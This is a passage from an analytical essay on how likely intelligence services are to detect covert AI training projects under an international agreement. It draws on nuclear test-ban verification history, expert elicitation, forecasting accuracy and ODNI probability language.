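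Splitting a project among many sites has the opposite effect, because inspectors need to find only one of them. Parshall considers a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over about 130 clusters of 16 chips. Some 235,000 American sites could hide a cluster that small. If inspectors visited 5,300 of those sites (2.3%) at random over two years, their chance of missing all 130 clusters would be about 5%. Every site also adds people who might notice something, such as technicians, electricians and building staff.

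Usually nobody knows how many projects there are, so an analyst must use an expected number, as Allison and Herzog do. Their nuclear estimate is 0.05 attempts a year, or 0.5 over ten years, based partly on the assumption that ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret program. At the middle rate, 74% of attempts would escape detection, so the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years is 0.37, and the chance of at least one is 31%. With ten times as many attempts, that chance would be 98%. If a dangerous AI project needs only a few dozen people and $16 million of chips, there are far more than ten possible organisers, and the nuclear estimate is probably too low for AI.

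The risk of detection can deter some attempts as well as expose others. In a simple model that Parshall uses, a rational organiser goes ahead only if the chance of getting caught times the penalty is less than the chance of escaping times the gain. Deterrence then requires a penalty about 2.9 times the gain if the chance of detection is 26%, and about 33 times the gain if it is 3%. An organiser who expects superintelligence to bring enormous power may not see any penalty as that large.

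### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Several inputs have no data behind them, including the rate for people outside the team, the share of chip sales that a service can trace, and the effect of suspicion. Structured expert elicitation is a formal way to obtain such numbers from specialists and combine their answers. *Expert Elicitation* describes a version called the classical model, or Cooke's method, in which experts also answer calibration questions, which come from their field and have known answers.

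The experts give ranges as well as best guesses. An expert is well calibrated if their 90% ranges contain the true answer about nine times out of ten. Experts also get credit for narrow ranges, because otherwise they could score well with ranges too wide to be useful. The organisers combine the two scores into a weight for each expert and apply those weights to the experts' answers on questions where the true answer is unknown.

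For covert AI projects, one calibration question could be how many months passed between the start of a secret reactor and the first intelligence report on it, with the answer taken from a newly declassified file. Another could be how many of a cloud company's chips an unpublished audit failed to locate. These questions test knowledge close to what the estimate needs, but skill at estimating how long it took to detect old reactors may not carry over to AI.

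The method has done well in its own tests. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them. In an earlier set of 45 studies, they did so in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the earlier comparison used the method's own scoring formula and tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which tends to favor performance weights. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that testing the weights on the target questions is rarely possible, because the true answers seldom become known.

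*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which weighting experts equally did about as well as the alternatives, or only slightly worse. It also repeats a warning that ten calibration questions are too few to tell whether someone is well calibrated. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments, far more than a busy intelligence officer will make.

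How the answers are combined also matters. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of making a single prediction from several experts. They found that averaging the experts' full probability distributions and taking the median of the result gave a 29% improvement over simply averaging their best guesses. Weighting the experts by performance as well raised the improvement to 58%. Organisers can therefore get about half of the gain without scoring anyone, as long as they ask for full ranges and combine them before reducing them to a single number.

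Suppose three experts put the yearly rate for the people channel at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20, and the other channels stay at their middle values. The chances of detection within three years are then 16%, 26% and 53%, with an equal-weight average of 32%. If the experts were instead weighted 60%, 30% and 10% based on their answers to calibration questions, the average would be 23%. Because those weights would rest on only ten questions, the organisers should publish both averages and the three original answers.

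## Testing the estimate and reporting its uncertainty

The outcome of a single project can't validate an estimate such as a 26% chance of detection over three years. If a service found the project, that would fit an estimate of 78% better than one of 26%, but it wouldn't refute either. To validate the estimate, testers would need many hidden projects that they already knew about, so that they could count the misses as well as the finds. Seismologists have had such a set for nuclear tests since the 1960s, but nobody has one for AI projects.

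### Measuring detection against size

An underground nuclear explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does, and the chance that a station notices either depends mainly on its magnitude. Ringdal (1977) described that chance with a curve:

G(m) = Φ((m − μ)/σ)

Here m is the magnitude and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The station detects half of all events at magnitude μ and 90% at μ + 1.28σ, so a larger σ means that the chance of detection rises more gradually. There is plenty of data for fitting the curve, because thousands of earthquakes occur every year and other stations record the ones that a given station misses.

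The International Monitoring System is a worldwide network of sensors for detecting violations of the 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear tests. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) put the network's 90% detection threshold at magnitude 3.8 for the whole world and 3.4 for Asia, Europe and North Africa. In hard rock that carries seismic waves well, magnitude is about 4.45 + log Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons, so magnitude 3.8 corresponds to 0.22 kilotons. In rock that carries the waves poorly, the same magnitude corresponds to 0.56 kilotons.

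Seismologists can also check such figures. Pennington (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the International Monitoring Systems Detection Capability*, notes that estimates of the main network's capability had come from theoretical calculations. In an empirical test, Pennington and Price found that the chance of detection reached 90% only at magnitude 4.0. If the magnitude scales are the same, the network needs an explosion about 1.6 times as large as the calculations implied. The threshold also changes from day to day, and *Near real-time monitoring of the IMS event detection capability* (2019) lists noisy stations, large earthquakes and outages among the reasons.

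Even this system can't always determine whether a nuclear test took place if the explosion was below the threshold. The United States says that China carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, with a magnitude of about 2.75 according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the network, replied that it had seen nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. It said it could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, including all six tests that North Korea has declared. It later added that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but that it could not determine their cause from those data alone.

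Under the National Research Council's formula for western China, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about 20 tonnes. But PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* explains that the United States accuses China of muffling the explosion in an underground cavity. If the cavity weakened the signal tenfold, the yield would be about 200 tonnes. Small earthquakes could also produce the same seismic record.

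Nothing comparable exists for covert AI projects, except perhaps for satellite pictures. The test in which software found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones gives a crude detection curve with very few points. Analysts could improve it cheaply by testing the software on hundreds of known sites. They have no such way to measure how often a landlord or a rejected job candidate talks to a foreign intelligence service.

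### The 1963 dispute over inspections

Seismologists who first studied how to detect underground nuclear tests had almost as little evidence as analysts of covert AI projects have now. When Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss how to monitor a nuclear test ban, they had seismic records from only one underground nuclear explosion. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) compares the early estimates with what seismologists learned later.

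The most influential estimate was far too pessimistic. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was apparent that the true number was about zero. Romney had combined three quantities, and all three erred in the direction that made monitoring look harder:

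| Quantity | Romney in 1959 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more per year | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude a dense network reliably detects | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Yield that gives magnitude 4.75 | 19 kilotons | 10 in Nevada, 2.5 at the main Soviet site |

The rates for people, purchases and technical traces in the AI estimate could likewise all err in the same direction.

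Explosions of known size and location exposed mistakes that experts had not anticipated. In 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device in a New Mexico salt dome. American scientists had expected salt to weaken the signal, but the signal was stronger than that from a five-kiloton test in Nevada. They also found that the usual analysis placed the explosion about 130 kilometres underground instead of 350 metres, an error that would have led them to classify it as an earthquake.

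At first, the United States based the number of inspections it demanded fairly directly on its technical estimates. In 1960 it proposed inspecting about 30% of unidentified seismic events, which it expected to mean 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. By 1962, better data had reduced the expected number of unidentified Soviet events of magnitude 4.75 or more to between 10 and 15 a year. The 30% rule would then have given three to five inspections, close to the two or three that the Soviet Union was offering. Yet the United States was asking for eight to ten late that year and, according to Time, for seven in February 1963. Part of the difference was technical, because the United States now also wanted to ban smaller tests, which were harder to identify.

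If 12 earthquakes and one secret test looked suspicious in a given year, three random inspections would have a 23% chance of including the test, and seven would have a 54% chance. Seismologists could calculate those percentages, but they could not tell a government how low a chance to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls both three and seven political judgments about how much uncertainty was tolerable. American negotiators, however, held that inspections were a scientific necessity as well as a political one, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*.

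The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying. The two sides also disagreed about what the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered in private, with no interpreter present. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that the Soviets understood him to be offering two to four inspections, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

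In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, President Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, pointed out that 38% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands, which had no important military installations. He argued that the United States could accept three inspections a year for the whole country if it got two more for the islands alone. He judged that this would deter cheating about as well as five inspections anywhere. But in July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections, and the treaty that followed left underground tests legal. Countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the end of the 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963.

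For an AI agreement, analysts could give negotiators a table showing the chance of detection at each level of search effort. For a cluster that shares a meter with a larger customer, increasing site visits from 80 to 400 a year raised the first-year chance of detection from 2% to 10%. The negotiators would still have to decide whether that gain justified 320 more foreign visits a year.

### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

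Another kind of evidence is the track record of the people who make such estimates. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, observe that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, but a Canadian unit did. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 of the unit's analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a probability from 0/10 to 10/10.

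In 94% of cases, the event happened when the forecasters had rated it more likely than not, or failed to happen when they hadn't. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than their numbers implied, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes corrected most of this afterward by making the numbers more extreme, for example by treating 7.5 out of 10 as 9. This reduced the typical gap between forecast and outcome frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

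About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was too vague, and Mandel and Barnes left them out of their main results. They checked whether the exclusion mattered using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Including the unclear cases as partial outcomes raised the analysts' score only from 0.074 to 0.090.

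Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubt that the result applies widely. About 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year, and the analysts answered more than half of the questions almost perfectly, so many of the questions may have been easy. Raters called 55% of the forecasts "harder", but they did so after the outcomes were known, and Tetlock and Mellers ask what the raters were comparing those forecasts with.

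Hidden projects raise a more basic difficulty, because the scorer may never learn whether they existed. If an analyst puts the chance that a country has a covert AI project at 10% and no project ever comes to light, the scorer would record that there was none and give the analyst an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even if one existed. Outcomes were unclear for a fifth of the Canadian sample, but they would normally be unclear for hidden projects.

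Covert projects are also probably rare, whereas the events the Canadian analysts forecast happened about half the time. It takes hundreds of forecasts to tell whether events rated at 1% happen 1% of the time or 3%. An analyst who always answered "no project" could have an excellent record until the first project succeeded. Tetlock and Mellers make a similar point about forecasters whose only mistake is failing to predict a world war.

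Analysts can still practise on questions whose answers they will later learn, such as how many undeclared clusters inspectors will find in an agreement's first year. Good scores would justify trusting their judgment of inspections somewhat more, but would be little evidence that they judge human sources well.

### A confident false detection

In October 2002, the US intelligence estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, American searchers found neither the weapons nor a nuclear program being rebuilt. The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, calls the analysis flawed and lists the estimate among those that used confidence language without explaining it.

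The probability estimated here is the chance of finding a project that exists. A service could raise its score by making more accusations, so a fair test must also include innocent sites and count how many the service accuses. If every confident conclusion counted as a detection, the mistaken 2002 judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction would count as a success. In an AI agreement, a false accusation could lead a government to withdraw or to attack a harmless building.

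Iraq also shows how a service's past mistakes can affect its next judgment. Before 1991 outsiders badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program, and in 2002 the United States overestimated it. One case isn't enough to establish that the first mistake caused the second. But Tetlock and Mellers describe a pattern in which agencies respond to criticism by changing how readily they raise an alarm, without getting better at telling real threats from false ones. A detection rate from one decade may therefore reflect a service's suspicion at the time as well as its skill.

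### Planting projects for services to find

Governments could create some of the missing evidence by setting up mock secret projects and seeing whether their own intelligence services, or each other's, find them. Each project's staff would buy chips, rent a building and hire people in the ordinary way, but run only harmless computations. A few referees would know where each project was. The services would know that a trial was under way but not how many projects it involved. The referees would record which projects the services found and every innocent site the services accused.

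Twenty planted projects lasting one year each would be enough to tell the low, middle and high totals apart fairly well. The chance that the services find none is exp(−20λ):

| Total rate per year | Expected finds among 20 projects | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (low) | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.10 (middle) | 1.9 | 14% |
| 0.50 (high) | 7.9 | Less than 0.01% |

If an analyst had considered the three totals equally likely, a trial with no detections would raise the probability of the low total to 86% and practically rule out the high one. Twenty full sets of chips would cost about $320 million, but the referees could rent the chips or reuse them across trials.

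A trial would test some channels better than others. The staff would know their government had approved the work, so they wouldn't have the usual reasons to expose it. But the landlord, the chip seller and the candidates who turned down a job would not know this, and could behave much as they would around a real project. A trial could therefore measure part of the 0.04 a year assumed for people around the project.

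The other side might not trust the trial. In 1960 the United States planned small nuclear explosions to study how well seismologists could detect them, and the Soviet Union objected that the Americans might use them to develop weapons. The nuclear explosions never went ahead because the two sides did not agree on safeguards, though the program's chemical explosions did. A country could likewise use a planted AI project to hide a real one. Referees from both countries would probably need to inspect the planted project's computers, which would be easier if each such project ran only a standard program that both sides had approved in advance.

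### Secrecy, adaptation, new technology and the choice of cases

Even after good trials, the estimate would depend on a historical record that is partly secret. The National Research Council, for example, described US monitoring capabilities only in a classified version of its work. If the secret files contained four more discoveries of weapons programs, each after two hidden years, the record would grow from 4 discoveries in 30 hidden years to 8 in 38, and the three-year chance of detection would rise from 33% to 47%. If they instead contained four more failures to detect a program, each lasting five years, the chance would fall to 21%. Historians with access to the files could publish the number of discoveries and the total hidden years. The rate calculation needs only those two figures, and with enough cases combined they should reveal little about any source.

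Organisers will also respond to what they learn about the search, which makes detection rates from past programs too high. If they halved the rates for purchases and technical traces, the middle estimate would fall from 26% to 20%. Seismologists deal with this by calculating a separate figure for a determined evader. The National Academies judged that an evader in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to keep even a fully muffled explosion below one kiloton to hold the chance of detection to 10% or less.

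Adapting to avoid detection can be harder than calculations suggest, though. In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that a large cavity could weaken an explosion's signal by a factor of up to 300, while a government panel thought a factor of ten more likely. When the United States later tried to prepare such a cavity for a 100-ton explosion, it planned to spend a year and $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction. In trials for AI, a separate team should therefore design the planted projects and revise them after each round, so that the trials measure how much precautions help and how much time they take.

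The estimate needs a date because technology changes for both secret projects and the services looking for them. If the total detection rate starts at 0.10 per year and falls by 20% a year as dangerous projects come to need less hardware, a project starting now has a 20% chance of being detected within three years. If the rate instead rises by 20% a year as services get better tools, the chance is 33%. For a project starting ten years from now, the same trends give three-year chances of 2% and 92%. Neither trend is a forecast, but the gap between them is a good reason to recalculate the estimate every year instead of using the present figure for the whole life of an agreement.

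People who accept all of these numbers may still disagree about which past cases to use. The three-year chance of detection was 33% for the dated weapons programs and 11% for the three small efforts. Tetlock and Mellers, writing about forecasting research in general, say nobody yet knows how to define the populations to sample from. Each group here is so small that its interval contains the other's result, so the choice matters less than it might seem. An analyst should choose the group before calculating the answer and publish both groups' results. These steps will not help if secret AI projects differ greatly from both groups, and only trials could show whether they do.

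### Reporting the result

A reported estimate should state the event, the kind of project, the period and who is searching. "Services would probably miss it" leaves out all four. Vague wording has misled governments before. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he took as encouraging.

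US intelligence agencies now have a standard for this. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq estimate, Congress required them to check whether their analysis properly expressed uncertainty, and a 2007 directive put the requirement into practice. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, comes from the office that oversees the agencies. It ties seven sets of words to probabilities:

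| Term | Probability | Three-year result for the example project |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | 3%, low rates |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | 14%, if the agreement adds little |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | 26%, middle rates |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | 78%, high rates |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | |
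| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | |

The middle estimate is "unlikely", but the range from the low to the high estimate covers five of the scale's seven terms. A single word would hide most of that uncertainty, so the numbers should go beside it. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, the scale is cumbersome and analysts seldom use it. That objection may be fair for a quick phone call, but negotiators deciding how many inspections to demand need the numbers.

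ODNI also separates likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is, and forbids analysts to put the two in the same sentence. Applied to the example project, the result might read:

> With an AI agreement in force, a foreign intelligence service is unlikely (about 26%, range 3% to 78%) to detect a project with 30 staff and 500 H100-equivalents within three years if the host country is not already under suspicion. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have almost no data on how often people around such a project would talk.

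The range combines judgments about low and high rates, so analysts shouldn't present it as a 95% interval. ODNI's standard also requires them to distinguish evidence from assumptions and to explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong. The 4 discoveries in 30 program-years are evidence, although they depend on someone's choice of dates. The rate of 0.04 a year for people around the project is an assumption, and without it the middle estimate would fall to 16%.

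### Undetectable cheating and worst-case thinking

Baker warns that an AI agreement might be infeasible if its members could not verify compliance, even if they agreed on the rules. A 3% chance of detection seems to confirm that fear. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, however, Panda and James McKeon (2026) argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. They concede that governments find it harder to set aside the worst case as the possible harm grows. They also note that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political.

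Romney's estimate supports their warning, since it helped make a full test ban look impossible to police when it was much closer to feasible. But a few small undetected nuclear tests would hardly have changed the military balance, whereas a single undetected AI project could matter enormously if Byrnes is right about how little hardware superintelligence needs. That potential harm gives a government good reason to spend more on preventing such a project, but it doesn't make the low estimate of the detection rate any more likely to be correct.

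The worst case for detection also raises the overall risk only modestly. If there is again a 10% chance that a country has a project like the example, the chance that such a project exists and escapes detection for three years is 7.4% with the middle rates and 9.7% with the low ones. Doubling the chance that someone attempts a project would raise the risk more, to about 15% with the middle rates. However, the chances of an attempt and of detection are connected, since organisers who expect to escape are more likely to try. A government would then have to compare the risk of an undetected project with the risk of having no agreement, under which the same project would not need to hide.
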